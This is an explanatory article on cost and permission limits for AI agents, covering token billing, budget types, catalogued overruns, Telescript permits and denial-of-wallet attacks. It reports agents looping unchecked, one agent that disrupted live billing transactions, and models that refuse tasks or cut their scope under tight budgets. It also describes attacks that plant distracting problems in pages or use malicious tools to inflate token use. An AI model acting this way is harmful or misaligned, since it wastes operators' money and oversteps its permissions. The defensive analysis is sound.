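# Limits on what software agents may spend and how far they may act and coordinate

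## What agents consume and what a limit is

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out its own actions towards a goal set by someone else. Programmers have built such programs for decades. Some agents of the 1990s moved between computers on a network, carrying permits that limited the resources they could use on arrival. Most agents of 2026 are built around a large language model. They write and run code, search the web, pay for services and start further agents, sometimes for days, without a person approving each step. All of this uses resources, and whoever pays for them is often not watching. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with a $47,000 bill for agents that nobody had stopped.

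Operating systems have long capped the resources ordinary programs use, but an agent's use is harder to predict. Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." A programmer can inspect a fixed program and estimate what it will use, but an agent works out its steps while it runs, so nobody knows at the start how many steps there will be or what each will use.

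### The agent loop

The agent's program sends the model a text called the context, which contains the instructions, the task and a description of the available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. *How the agent loop works*, a guide from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, follows an agent as it fixes failing tests. On the first turn the agent runs the tests, and three fail. On the second it reads the two relevant files. On the third it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which pass, and on the fourth it reports that it has finished. Harder jobs take dozens of turns, and by default Anthropic's software doesn't limit turns or spending.

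The program has to keep the history between calls and normally resends all of it with each new one. Providers bill by the token, roughly a short word or part of one, so an early search result costs money again on every later step.

Suppose an agent starts with a context of 10,000 tokens, and each step adds 2,000 more, of which the model writes 500 and a tool returns 1,500. The model reads 10,000 tokens on the first step, 12,000 on the second and 28,000 on the tenth. Over *n* steps it reads 10,000*n* + 1,000*n*(*n* − 1) tokens, and the second term grows with the square of *n*. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million for input that the provider can reuse from an earlier call (a "cache read").

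| Steps | Input tokens read in total | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190,000 | $1.52 | $0.26 |
| 50 | 2,950,000 | $23.60 | $1.43 |
| 100 | 10,900,000 | $87.20 | $3.80 |

Ten times as many steps means 57 times as much reading. The text that the model writes, at $40 per million tokens, adds only $0.20 for ten steps and $2.00 for a hundred. (The sums ignore any surcharge for writing to the cache.)

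Caching greatly reduces this growth in cost. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026), an engineer on OpenAI's coding agent, acknowledges that the data sent over a conversation grows quadratically, but adds that with cache hits the work of running the model grows only linearly. The bill still has a quadratic part because cached tokens are cheap but not free. In the table, the cached cost rises about fifteenfold when the number of steps rises tenfold.

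A cache is also easy to lose. Caching works only where the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one, so adding a tool or switching models in mid-conversation can lose the cache. Trimming earlier turns to save money can do the same. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) explains that when a program shortens one earlier turn, the provider bills that turn and everything after it as new input. In the example above, losing the whole cache at step 100 raises the cost of that step's input from 6 cents to $1.66.

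Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove that on a chain of *n* steps where each step needs only the previous result, resending the full history requires total input on the order of *n*², while passing along only that result requires on the order of *n*. In real tasks, it is rarely clear in advance which earlier results will matter. Putting a whole task into a single call also reduces input, but it lowered reliability in the paper's experiments with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Most agents therefore resend their history at each step, and *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) put the accumulated use at about a million tokens per software issue. When the history approaches the limit of what the model can read at once, the program replaces the older part with a summary, which may omit instructions from early in the conversation.

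### The resources an operator can bound

Tokens are the obvious thing to count, but there is more than one way to count them. Anthropic's *Task budgets* documents a feature that gives a model a token allowance and counts each piece of text once, when the model first processes it. The provider bills for that text again at every call, at whatever price then applies. The hundred-step run above adds 200,000 tokens of new text and reads 10.9 million. A limit of one million tokens would not stop that run under Anthropic's count, but it would stop the run at step 28 if it applied to everything the model reads.

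A token count also doesn't measure what happens outside the model. A test suite can occupy a processor for an hour, or fill a machine's memory, while the model uses no tokens. Tool calls need a separate count, but even that limits only how many actions an agent takes, not how large they are, since one call may list a directory and another may place an order. Ye and Tan give sample allowances for a single task: 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of work and $5.00 in external costs.

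Elapsed time matters when someone is waiting, but it depends on the hardware as well as the agent. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test suite for general-purpose agents, accounts for this by basing its time limits on the slowest model on its list. Each attempt is allowed at least one and a half times as long as that model would need to process the largest prompt volume observed and write its full output allowance.

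Most of these resources can be measured in money, but what a given sum buys depends on prices. Anthropic cut its input price from $10 to $8 per million tokens between versions 5.1 and 5.2 of the Fable model, so the same dollar limit now covers 25% more input tokens.

The number of agents needs a limit because an agent can hand part of its task to sub-agents, each with its own loop and growing history. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 has coordinated more than a thousand sub-agents in testing.

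The last resource is the operator's attention, which Foster treats as scarce because one person can follow one agent closely but cannot follow hundreds. Each request for approval takes some of it, so a rule that requires a person to approve every purchase protects the bank balance but uses up the operator's attention.

### Rate limit, quota, budget and permission

People use these four words loosely. Google Cloud, for example, uses "quota" for limits on requests per minute, on the number of virtual machines and on the number of operations running at once. It helps to distinguish the four ideas by what happens after a refusal.

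A rate limit caps use per minute or per second, and an agent that reaches it can resume after waiting. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes an interface that refills an organisation's allowance continuously and normally includes the number of seconds to wait when it refuses a request.

A quota limits use over a longer period, such as a day or a month. An organisation on Anthropic's lowest standard tier may spend $500 per calendar month. Once it has spent that much, retrying won't work until the first of the next month, unless Anthropic grants a higher limit.

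A budget belongs to a task and doesn't reset daily. A task that has used up its budget stays stopped until someone grants more.

A permission determines whether an action may happen. A plain permission doesn't get used up, and money can't buy it. In *Agent libOS*, a design for a system that runs agents, Zhang (2026) requires every action to pass a permission check and a budget check, among others, and writes that "a budget does not authorize the operation it measures". An agent with $4 left but no permission to delete the company's database may not delete it, however little the deletion costs.

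A task can pass three of these checks and fail the fourth. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), another Anthropic guide, mentions a coding agent that retries a flaky test (one that passes or fails at random) until morning. Suppose it makes one attempt a minute, and each attempt takes one call and costs 10 cents on average. The operator has allowed the agent to run tests, so it passes the permission check. One call a minute is far below Anthropic's lowest standard rate limit for Fable 5.2, which is 4,000. Ten hours of retries cost $60, well within a monthly quota of $500. Only a budget for the task catches the problem, and a $5 budget would stop the agent after fifty attempts, in less than an hour.

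Large organisations use all of these together. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes the gateway through which a payments company's staff and programs reach outside models. The gateway has separate rules for who may use which model, how much they may spend and how fast. Each person has daily, weekly or monthly allowances, a workflow can have its own limit across all its users, and the first limit reached blocks the request.

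### Stopping at a limit and planning within a budget

An operating system caps a process's memory or processor time and kills the process if it exceeds the cap. Foster calls this reactive enforcement and argues that it suits agents badly. By the time the system enforces the cap, the agent may have spent the money or done something irreversible. The cap also doesn't depend on the value of the work, although a valuable goal may justify more spending than a trivial one. Foster therefore uses "limit" for a bound imposed from outside and "budget" for one that the agent reasons about. An agent with a budget estimates what its next action will cost, switches to a simpler method as the money runs low, or asks for more.

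Planning its spending can change what an agent does near the end of a task. An agent with only a cap (an enforced ceiling) that has spent $4.50 of $5.00 and still has to write its report may start another round of searching and reach the cap before writing it. An agent that plans would write the report at that point, using what it already has.

Anthropic offers both hard and soft limits. The dollar cap in its agent software is a hard limit, which holds whatever the agent does. A run that reaches the cap returns an error and no final result, though the operator can raise the cap and resume. The token allowance in *Task budgets* is a soft limit. A running countdown in the model's context helps it pace its work and finish in an orderly way, but Anthropic warns that the model may exceed the allowance to complete an action that would be worse to interrupt.

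Planning within a budget depends on forecasts, which are poor because token use varies from run to run and, as Ye and Tan point out, nobody can observe it until the call is over. Foster's paper, which is an argument and reports no experiments, recommends putting the important constraints in a small trusted mechanism outside the part that makes plans, because no one can check in advance every plan an agent might produce. The agent still plans within its budget, but the mechanism enforces the limit if the plan fails.

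Planning within a budget aims at what the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon called satisficing, from "satisfy" and "suffice". In the 1950s Simon observed that people lack the information, time and computing power to find the best option in most real decisions, so they search until they find one that is good enough and then stop. An agent therefore needs a standard for acceptable work as well as an allowance. Ye and Tan give the example of a code-reviewing agent that must correctly identify 80% of the issues. Without such a standard, an agent told to "improve this codebase" has no reason to stop until the money runs out.

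### What a tighter limit costs

In each of the cases that follow, lowering the limit reduces the most an operator can lose on one task, but it also stops some work that would have succeeded. For example, an operator might run a hundred tasks, of which ninety finish for under $2, eight need between $2 and $10, and two are stuck and will never finish. A cap of $10 loses $20 on the stuck tasks and lets the other ninety-eight finish. A cap of $2 cuts that loss to $4, saving $16, but it also stops the eight longer tasks after each has spent $2, which wastes $16.

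In November 2026, trial runs for *AGIBenchmark* showed that its planned output limits, the most generous on its list, cut off successful work by models that reason at length by default. *AGIBenchmark* raised both limits by one step before the test began. A soft limit can do similar damage before it is reached. Anthropic warns that a model given 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding may refuse the task or drastically reduce its scope. It advises measuring how much typical tasks use with no budget set, starting with a limit that 99 in 100 stay under, and adjusting from there.

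Where the balance lies depends on the task and on who bears the loss, but four questions make very different limits comparable.

- What does the limit cover? The two ways of counting tokens show how much hangs on the exact unit.
- Who enforces it? The component that can refuse or stop an action may be the agent's own program, the machine that hosts it or the provider that sells the service. A check inside the agent's program protects only against actions that go through that program.
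- When does enforcement act? A check before an action needs an estimate of its cost, while a check afterwards lets at least one action through. The invoice comes last of all.
- What does the limit cost in finished work? Answering this takes a comparison with the same tasks under a looser limit, or none.

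## How agents overspend: recorded overruns and deliberate attacks

An agent may overspend because of a fault in its software or instructions, or because someone deliberately makes it overspend. Many agents run on open-source frameworks, libraries that supply the agent loop and connect it to tools. Users of these frameworks report faults publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, searched such reports and catalogued 63 confirmed overruns and 47 related entries.

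### Khan's catalogue of overruns

Khan, an independent researcher, selected agent projects that at least 1,000 GitHub users had starred (roughly, bookmarked) and that either offered a budget setting or had a fault report whose title mentioned runaway spending. Khan then searched the fault reports of 21 such projects for terms like "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", which produced 167 candidates. Khan kept a report only if it stated a loss in money or tokens, described a specific mechanism, or contained an admission by the project's maintainers that the problem was real, which left 110.

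In the 63 confirmed cases, a user reported an overrun with symptoms that others could reproduce. The other 47 entries are evidence of missing controls. In 28, a maintainer acknowledged that a budget control was absent or broken. Another 14 are requests for such a control, and 5 are mixed. Khan sorted all 110 by their main mechanism.

| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
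| Retry loop | 27 | 12 | The agent repeats a step that keeps failing |
| Poor cost visibility | 22 | 9 | The operator can't see what the agent is using |
| Context growth | 13 | 7 | The text sent to the model keeps getting longer |
| Storage growth | 13 | 5 | Stored data drives up use |
| No budget control | 12 | 6 | The framework has no working cap on total spending |
| Delegation fan-out | 11 | 6 | Several sub-agents spend from one budget at once |
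| Dropped settings | 6 | 3 | The framework discards options meant for the provider |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 | One file turns into a very large number of tokens |

In one case, a single image passed as text overflowed a model's context by a factor of 31. In another, a component that only observed the agent's work used as many as two million tokens in one call.

Poor visibility lets the faults that cause overspending run longer. InfoQ (2026) reports that on Amazon's cloud service, a model call appears in the activity log within minutes, but its cost appears in the billing data about a day later. An operator whose alarm is based on the log can catch a runaway agent while it is still running, whereas an alarm based on spending may go off long after the agent has finished.

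The sums in the catalogue are modest. The largest confirmed loss, about $2,150, was reported by a single user and makes up most of the catalogue's monetary total. A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days when the program got stuck repeatedly summarising its conversation history. Other users filed at least ten similar reports about the tool later in 2025.

Maintainers often repaired such faults within a day or two of a report. Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it, but people seldom report charges they avoided, so the reports would mostly miss such cases.

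### A retry loop and a fan-out, step by step

Suppose an agent has to enter an invoice into an accounting system, and the invoice has no date. The agent calls the entry tool, which returns the error "invalid date". The agent's program adds this error to the context and calls the model again. The model tries a different date format, gets the same error, and tries another. No format will work because the date is missing, but the two-word error message doesn't indicate this.

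Each call is cheap, but the history the program resends grows with every failure. At the sizes and prices used in the previous section, a hundred attempts cost about $6 with caching and nearly $90 without.

A limit on attempts would end the loop. However, some failures are temporary, such as when a server is restarting, and an agent that gives up after three attempts fails tasks that would have succeeded on the fourth. A better rule would distinguish temporary errors from permanent ones, but this requires tools that report clearly what went wrong.

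When an orchestrator agent splits a task among several sub-agents that share a budget (fan-out), they can overspend it even if the spending check is correct for one agent. Khan reproduced this fault with three sub-agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and a shared cap of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent.

1. The first sub-agent's program checks whether the budget has room for a call that it estimates at 31 units. The counter shows nothing spent, so the call goes ahead.
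2. While the first sub-agent waits for the model's answer, the other two make the same check. The program records a cost only after a call returns, so the counter still shows nothing spent, and both of their calls go ahead too.
3. All three answers arrive. Each call cost 23 units, and the counter now shows 69.

The agents exceeded the cap in all thirty trials. An excess of 9 units is small, but it grows with the number of agents. A hundred sub-agents starting together would spend 2,300 units against the same cap of 60. This doesn't happen if the program sets money aside when it checks the cap, instead of recording the spending afterwards.

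### How far the counts can be trusted

Khan chose projects partly because they had shown budget trouble, and then searched them for words that describe it. Such a sample can show that the same faults recur in software that different people wrote independently, but not how often agents overspend, since that would require knowing how many runs went well. The rise from 18 entries in 2023 to 52 in 2025 doesn't show that the problem is getting worse, because the number of agent projects and users also grew in that time.

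As a partial check, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for cost problems, collected 3,461 reports and read 186 of them. Twelve of the 20 projects had at least one report that qualified, and the main mechanisms appeared again. This makes it less likely that the search terms created the pattern. But Khan was the only person to classify this second sample, often from only a title and a first comment, and the result is still a count of projects rather than runs.

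A second person labelled the entries of the main catalogue without seeing the first set of labels, and the two agreed on 101 of 113 ratings. (There are more ratings than entries because three ratings belong to entries that Khan later renumbered.) About half the entries are labelled "unfixed bug", so two people assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 40 times.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that takes out the luck:

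κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here the raters agreed on 61 more ratings than expected by chance, and the most they could have exceeded chance by was 73, so kappa is about 0.84. Khan's exact figure is 0.837, which is very good by the usual conventions.

However, the second rater's check covers only four labels: fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's statement and feature request. Khan also divides the entries into 63 confirmed incidents and 47 others, and describes this as a coarser editorial grouping. Eighty-two of the 110 entries carry one of the two bug labels, so arriving at 63 took a further judgement that the second rater's labels don't test. It is therefore safer to read the number of confirmed incidents as about sixty.

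Kappa was only 0.44 for the eight mechanisms. If both raters used the mechanisms in roughly the proportions of the table, they agreed on little more than half of the entries. They were fairly consistent on poor cost visibility (0.78) and media problems (0.65), but much less so on the others. Some disagreement is understandable because a retry loop also makes the context grow, so such an incident could go under either heading. Khan calls the grouping exploratory. The table is useful as a list of things that go wrong, but it is weak evidence that retry loops are the most common.

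### Two larger bills

The two best-known overruns are each more than twenty times as large as anything in the catalogue.

Ye and Tan cite a $47,000 bill at the start of their paper on agent contracts. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes it to GetOnStack, a company whose agents researched market data. The system cost $127 in its first week. Then agents started talking to one another and kept going for eleven days before anyone noticed. The total over four weeks reached $47,000.

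According to Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, the account first appeared on the blogging site Medium, and the news site Tech Startups picked it up in November 2025. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* names the engineer who published it as Teja Kusireddy. The later versions all seem to come from this one first-person account, but the versions differ on how the team discovered the bill. In RapidFlow Automation's version, the team found it on a dashboard, while in Anhaia's the dashboard looked healthy and the team learned of the problem from the monthly invoice. In Data Party THU's *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, apparently a repost of the original, the team watched the bill climb week by week.

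The weekly costs that RapidFlow Automation lists also add up to only $25,658, which leaves more than $21,000 of the reported total unexplained. GetOnStack went on to develop a platform for running agents, so it had a commercial interest in a dramatic story. A long and expensive loop between agents is quite believable, but the exact sum deserves little weight.

The second bill came from an agent reconciling anomalies in a financial-services company's accounts. The agent encountered a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept attempting corrections, made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and ran up about $50,000 in charges. No attacker was involved. This bill has a better source than the first. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, gives a full account and traces it to Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience*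 (2026), a report from Google's security consultancy. The case is also the headline of Pogorelec (2026), *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

Mandiant bases its report on field observations by its own staff and Google's threat analysts, so this account doesn't depend on the people who built the agent. But the company in the account is anonymous, and outsiders can't check its bill. The figures are at least consistent with each other. They come to about $3.30 a call, roughly the cost of having Claude Fable 5.2 read 400,000 tokens without caching, though Churchill doesn't say which services the agent was calling.

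A limit on requests alone would have let the agent carry on, because 15,000 calls an hour is 250 a minute, well within even Anthropic's lowest standard rate limit. A hard cap of $500 would have stopped it after about 150 calls, or a little over half a minute. Churchill recommends such a cap, checked before each paid action, and a rule that an agent stops and asks for help when it meets an error it can't resolve.

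A cap would not have solved every problem. Even 150 attempts might have done some damage, because the agent could write directly to the company's billing databases and its attempted corrections disrupted live transactions. Preventing that takes a narrower permission, such as one that lets the agent propose corrections but not apply them.

The two cases also differ in speed. If the whole $47,000 was spent during the eleven-day loop, the system spent about $4,300 a day, and a daily check of the bill would have limited the loss to roughly that amount. The accounting agent spent more than ten times that in less than an hour. The loss is roughly the rate of spending multiplied by the time until something stops it, so a daily review that is adequate for a slow loop comes too late for a fast one.

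### Deliberate attacks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes "unbounded consumption" among the main risks of applications built on language models. It ranks sixth on the 2026 list, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *AI Agents Trigger Runaway Costs for Enterprises Running Automated Workflows*. The entry covers accidents, such as runaway loops, and "denial of wallet" attacks, in which an attacker leaves a service running but drives up its owner's costs.

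Some attackers steal the credentials a company uses to access a model. They want the computing power, and the bill is a side effect. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports a warning from Mandiant and Google's threat analysts that such thefts have cost some victims more than $100,000 in a single day. Automatic cutoffs may come too late. A practitioner quoted by InfoQ pointed out that Amazon's budget actions run on a refresh schedule, so a thief may have hours before the cutoff takes effect, which is enough time to run up the entire $14,000 loss under discussion.

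Other attackers make the agent itself do unnecessary work, without touching its credentials. *Clawdrain* (2026) surveys research on these attacks. Early studies made a model produce one very long answer, and later ones targeted its reasoning or the agent's whole loop of actions. Attacks that make an agent keep repeating the same steps often ruin the task too, so someone is likely to notice, but attacks that leave the final answer correct are harder to catch.

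Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, studied an attack of this quieter kind. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for that text and often hide it from the user. Kumar and colleagues placed distracting problems in material, such as a web page or a file in a code repository, that the model would read while answering an ordinary question. The model worked on these problems but left them out of its answer, which was still correct.

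In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested malicious versions of tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services. These tools drew the agent into a long series of wordy calls before returning the correct result.

| Study and setting | What increased | Reported increase |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, questions on current facts (FreshQA) | Reasoning tokens | 13 times |
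| Kumar and colleagues, reading comprehension (SQuAD) | Reasoning tokens | 46 times |
| Kumar and colleagues, multi-step reasoning (MuSR) | Reasoning tokens | 12 times |
| Kumar and colleagues, images | Reasoning tokens | Up to 2.7 times |
| Kumar and colleagues, coding agents | Reasoning tokens | Up to 17 times |
| Zhou and colleagues, six models using tools | Output tokens | 65 to 658 times |

These figures are approximate. *OverThink* gives different figures in different places, both 27 and 13 for FreshQA and both 12.7 and 17 for coding agents. The largest multiple in *Beyond Max Tokens* comes from a very small baseline. Mistral Large normally needed only 87 output tokens for the task but used 57,255 under attack. At Fable 5.2's output price, that would raise the cost of the task from a third of a cent to $2.29. A service that handles 10,000 such tasks a day would pay about $23,000 a day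 if all of them were under attack, instead of $35.

Zhou and colleagues tested six models in a simulator, including Llama 3.3 70B and GLM-4.5-Air. All six are older than the leading models of late 2026. It is therefore uncertain how much the same tools would inflate a current agent's use. Kumar and colleagues tested working coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code. They also found that newer generations of models use up to 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens, at higher prices, which gives this type of attack more room to increase spending.

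### Which defences help

Filters that look for suspicious text did badly in both studies. Each planted problem looks harmless on its own, and the final answer shows no sign of the attack. Kumar and colleagues conclude that existing defences were largely ineffective or made the model worse at its real task. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, standard prompt filters and monitors of the agent's output seldom flagged the attack. Llama 3.3 70B still completed 96.2% of the tasks in one test set, compared with 98.1% with non-malicious tools, so an operator who watched only the success rate would have seen just a small drop.

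Token use is much harder to disguise. The attack raised the same model's output from an average of 260 tokens per task to 81,830. A limit set just above what 99 in 100 ordinary tasks use, as Anthropic advises for its task budgets, would have stopped the attack at a small fraction of that total.

The limit has to cover the whole task. Zhou and colleagues capped each call at 16,384 output tokens, but the attack got around the cap by spreading its output over several calls. Khan warns that the usual maximum output setting may not limit the hidden reasoning that a provider bills for, and recommends the provider's own reasoning controls as the main protection.

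An operator can also restrict which tools and sources the agent uses. This addresses the cause, because the attacks in both papers depend on the agent trusting something the attacker controls. But it also makes the agent less useful, since its work often requires reading unfamiliar pages and code.

### When a cap becomes a denial of service

A hard cap limits the bill whatever the cause, but only by refusing work. An attacker who can't run up a large bill can still use up the budget, and the service then turns everyone away until the budget resets or somebody raises it. Likewise, if a thief with stolen credentials draws on the same capped account as the company's own agents, those agents stop too when the thief uses up the budget.

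Suppose a service has 4,000 users who each make five requests a day at 2 cents each. Ordinary use costs $400 a day, and the operator sets a daily cap of $500. An attacker who can make a request cost $2.50 can use up the whole cap with 200 requests early in the morning. The cap limits the operator's loss to $500 but leaves all 4,000 users without service for the rest of the day. Without it, the operator would have to pay for the whole attack, but users would not notice it. An hourly cap would shorten the outage but would also refuse honest users at busy times.

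Per-user budgets limit the damage better. If each user may spend 50 cents a day, five times the ordinary amount, and the program checks the balance before every model call, the attacker's account stops at about 50 cents, and using up the $500 takes a thousand accounts. The protection depends on how hard it is to open an account. Mandiant reports that attackers already automate registration and pool accounts to get around billing limits on commercial AI services, so an operator may want to give new or unverified accounts a smaller allowance.

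Individual budgets have drawbacks too. An honest user with one unusually large request is refused even on a day when most of the $500 is unspent. The allowances also add up to $2,000, four times the total cap, so the operator hasn't guaranteed anyone their 50 cents. It could guarantee only 12.5 cents each, barely more than ordinary use. The payments company's gateway described in the previous section combines personal allowances with limits on whole workflows, but a few people can still use up a shared workflow limit of that sort.

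Per-user budgets also do little against attacks that arrive through a web page or a tool, because the users making the requests are the victims. If a poisoned page makes each 2-cent request cost 13 times as much, a user's 50-cent budget runs out during the second request. Kumar and colleagues note that users who hit a token limit this way may pay for an incomplete or empty answer.

A separate limit for each tool or source works better in this case. When one tool uses far more than usual, the agent's program can block it and leave the rest of the budget for another way of doing the task. If no other tool can do the job, the task fails, because tools like those Zhou and colleagues built withhold the useful result until the end.

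## Telescript permits: limits carried by the agent

A cap on an account or tool works as long as the agent has to use that account or tool. In the early 1990s General Magic, a California software company, designed agents that left their owner's computer and ran on other people's. Its language for writing them, Telescript (1994), attached the limits to the agent itself in a record called a permit.

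### Agents, places and engines

White (1996), in *Mobile Agent White Paper*, explains why a program might travel. An ordinary program deletes the old files on a distant server by requesting a list of files and then sending a separate command for each deletion. Counting replies, *n* deletions take 2(*n* + 1) messages. A Telescript user instead sends one message containing an agent, which picks out the old files and deletes them there. This suited the slow, expensive wireless networks of the time. General Magic also hoped for an electronic marketplace where agents would compare camera prices or book theatre tickets while their owners were offline.

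Telescript agents travelled between places, each of which offered a service, such as selling tickets. One computer could host many places, and a program called the engine ran the places and agents on it. General Magic's patent *System and method for distributed computation*, by White, Helgeson and Steedman, describes how an engine suspends an agent and preserves its state for the move. The agent then continues from its next instruction at the destination. Telescript gave an agent no direct access to the host computer, so everything it did went through the engine, which could refuse or stop it.

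### What a permit contains

General Magic's *Telescript Language Reference* (1995) lists the entries in a permit. These are the main ones:

| Entry | What it controls | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Travelling to another place | Yes or no |
| Send | Making copies of itself and sending them to other places | Yes or no |
| Create | Creating other agents or places | Yes or no |
| Charge | Charging another agent for a service | Yes or no |
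| Grant and deny | Raising or lowering the limits of certain other agents | Yes or no |
| Age | Lifetime | Seconds |
| Extent | Size | Bytes |
| Charges | Total spending | Teleclicks |
| Priority | How readily the engine runs the agent when others are waiting | −20 to 20 |

A permit combines permissions with a budget. It contains no rate limit, though a low priority makes an agent give way to others. A programmer who fills in nothing gets a permit with every right and no limit on lifetime, size or spending.

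The teleclick is Telescript's unit of account. Engines charge teleclicks for the resources an agent uses, and other agents can charge them for services. A region is a group of computers under one operator, who decides how many teleclicks each resource costs there. The same allowance may therefore buy a lot of computing in one region and very little in another.

### From creation to termination

When an agent or a place creates a new agent, the new agent receives its first permit, the native permit. The creator can't grant any right or amount it lacks, and the engine deducts the new agent's allowance from the creator's.

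Two more permits apply when the agent travels, one set by the region and the other by the place. Before admitting an agent, the place can check how many seconds and teleclicks it has left, and may refuse entry or impose tighter terms. Valente (1994), of General Magic, gives the example of a place that admits an agent but allows it only 100 teleclicks there. An agent can request particular terms in advance, but the place doesn't have to grant them.

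The engine combines the permits by taking the strictest value of each entry:

effective limit = min(native, regional, local)

"No" counts as less than "yes", and any number counts as less than "unlimited". When the agent leaves a place, that place's restrictions lapse and those of the next one apply. White calls this renegotiating the permit on each trip.

If an agent tries something its permit forbids, such as copying itself, the engine blocks the action and reports an error, and the agent can carry on with something else. But if the agent uses more time, space or teleclicks than these three permits allow, the engine destroys it. Before destroying it, the engine raises an error in each piece of code the agent was running, so that objects belonging to others can return to a consistent state. These objects use their own owners' resources to do this, because the agent has none left.

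An agent that is destroyed for exhausting its permit can't report what it has found. Telescript therefore lets an agent impose a temporary permit on itself, which produces an error when it runs out. White's sample program, a shopping agent that waits for a price to fall, limits itself to 90% of its remaining time and teleclicks. If it reaches that limit, it stops shopping and uses the other 10% to return home.

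### An example with numbers

Suppose a user creates an agent with 1,000 teleclicks and the right to copy itself, and sends it to find the cheapest camera. This example uses invented prices and assumes that travel is free.

The agent first visits a directory, which admits it under Valente's limit of 100 teleclicks. The agent pays 30 for a list of three shops and uses 10 on computing. It now has 960 left in total, but may spend only 60 more in the directory.

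It then tries to send a copy of itself to each shop, giving each copy 200 teleclicks. The engine refuses, because this would take 600 and the directory's limit leaves only 60. The agent has to move to a place with no such limit and try again. This time the engine deducts the 600, which leaves the original agent with 360.

The first two copies get their prices and come back. The third reaches a faulty shop that never gives a valid answer, and it keeps asking, using 1 teleclick per attempt. After 200 attempts it has no teleclicks left, and the engine destroys it when it tries again.

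| Agent | Allowance | Spent | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, after funding the copies | 400 | 40 | 360 |
| First copy | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| Second copy | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Third copy | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 410 | 590 |

The third copy's retry loop used 200 teleclicks and could not spend the other 800. Under White's 90% rule, the copy would have stopped after 180 attempts and returned home to report the fault. The two successful copies can transfer their 230 unspent teleclicks to the original if their permits let them raise another agent's limits.

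When one agent tries to charge another more than it has left, the engine rejects the charge, so a shop cannot destroy a copy of an agent by sending it an enormous bill.

White wrote about a marketplace that didn't exist yet, so his paper has no figures on how often permits stopped useful work. His example suggests how they could. The directory's limit blocked a step that the user had authorised and the agent could afford, and a fourth copy that needed 250 teleclicks to finish a legitimate search would have been terminated while the original still had money.

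### Copying and meeting

In *Info on Telescript*, Johnson (1994) forwarded a summary by Ashley McClenaghan, an engineer at a company other than Telescript's developer. McClenaghan thought secure permits were crucial to stop agents from cloning themselves until the system crashed.

A permit can prevent this by withholding the right to copy. An agent that has the right must still divide its finite allowance among the copies. If every agent needs at least 10 teleclicks to do anything, an allowance of 1,000 can support at most 100 working agents. The engine deducts each share before the copy starts, so copies on different computers don't need to check a shared counter. This avoids the overspending that Khan reproduced with three sub-agents under one cap.

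The lifetime limit has no such protection. Telescript counts each agent's age from that agent's own creation, so a copy made in the last minute of a one-hour lifetime apparently gets a full hour. Successive copies could keep running for many times the original lifetime, until the teleclicks ran out.

The permit has no entry for meetings, which let two agents in the same place call on each other's functions. One agent requests a meeting, and the engine passes the request to the other, which can refuse. The permit still affects who can meet, because an agent without the right to travel can't reach agents elsewhere.

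Refusing a meeting also takes computing time, which counts against the refusing agent's allowance. An agent can therefore use up another's allowance by repeatedly asking to meet it, which General Magic lists among Telescript's known safety limitations. This is a small version of the denial-of-wallet attacks on today's agents.

### Trusting the host to count

Several other limitations on General Magic's list come from the host's power over visiting agents. A region can set unexpectedly high prices, and an agent arriving there may use up its allowance before it has done anything useful. A place can also tighten an agent's permit after letting it in. The right to travel is one of the entries it can restrict, so a place could apparently keep an agent from leaving while its allowance ran down, although McClenaghan had gathered that no legal place could hold visiting agents to ransom.

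A more basic problem is that the limits work only if every engine counts honestly. In *D'Agents*, a paper about their own system of travelling agents, Gray, Kotz and colleagues at Dartmouth College (1998) point out that Telescript assumed all machines were trustworthy. A limit that spanned several machines was therefore a counter that went down as the agent travelled. A dishonest host could put the counter back up, or charge for work it hadn't done. When an agent entered a new region, Telescript verified on whose behalf it was acting, but this didn't show whether the previous region had kept its accounts correctly.

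If hosts ignore the agent's record and apply only their own limits, nothing limits total use. If every machine on a network allows each visiting agent one minute of processor time, an agent that visits 1,000 machines gets nearly 17 hours. Gray and colleagues also describe an agent that creates two children on different machines, each of which creates two more, and so on. After twenty rounds there have been about two million agents. At a minute each, they have used four years of processor time without breaking any machine's rule.

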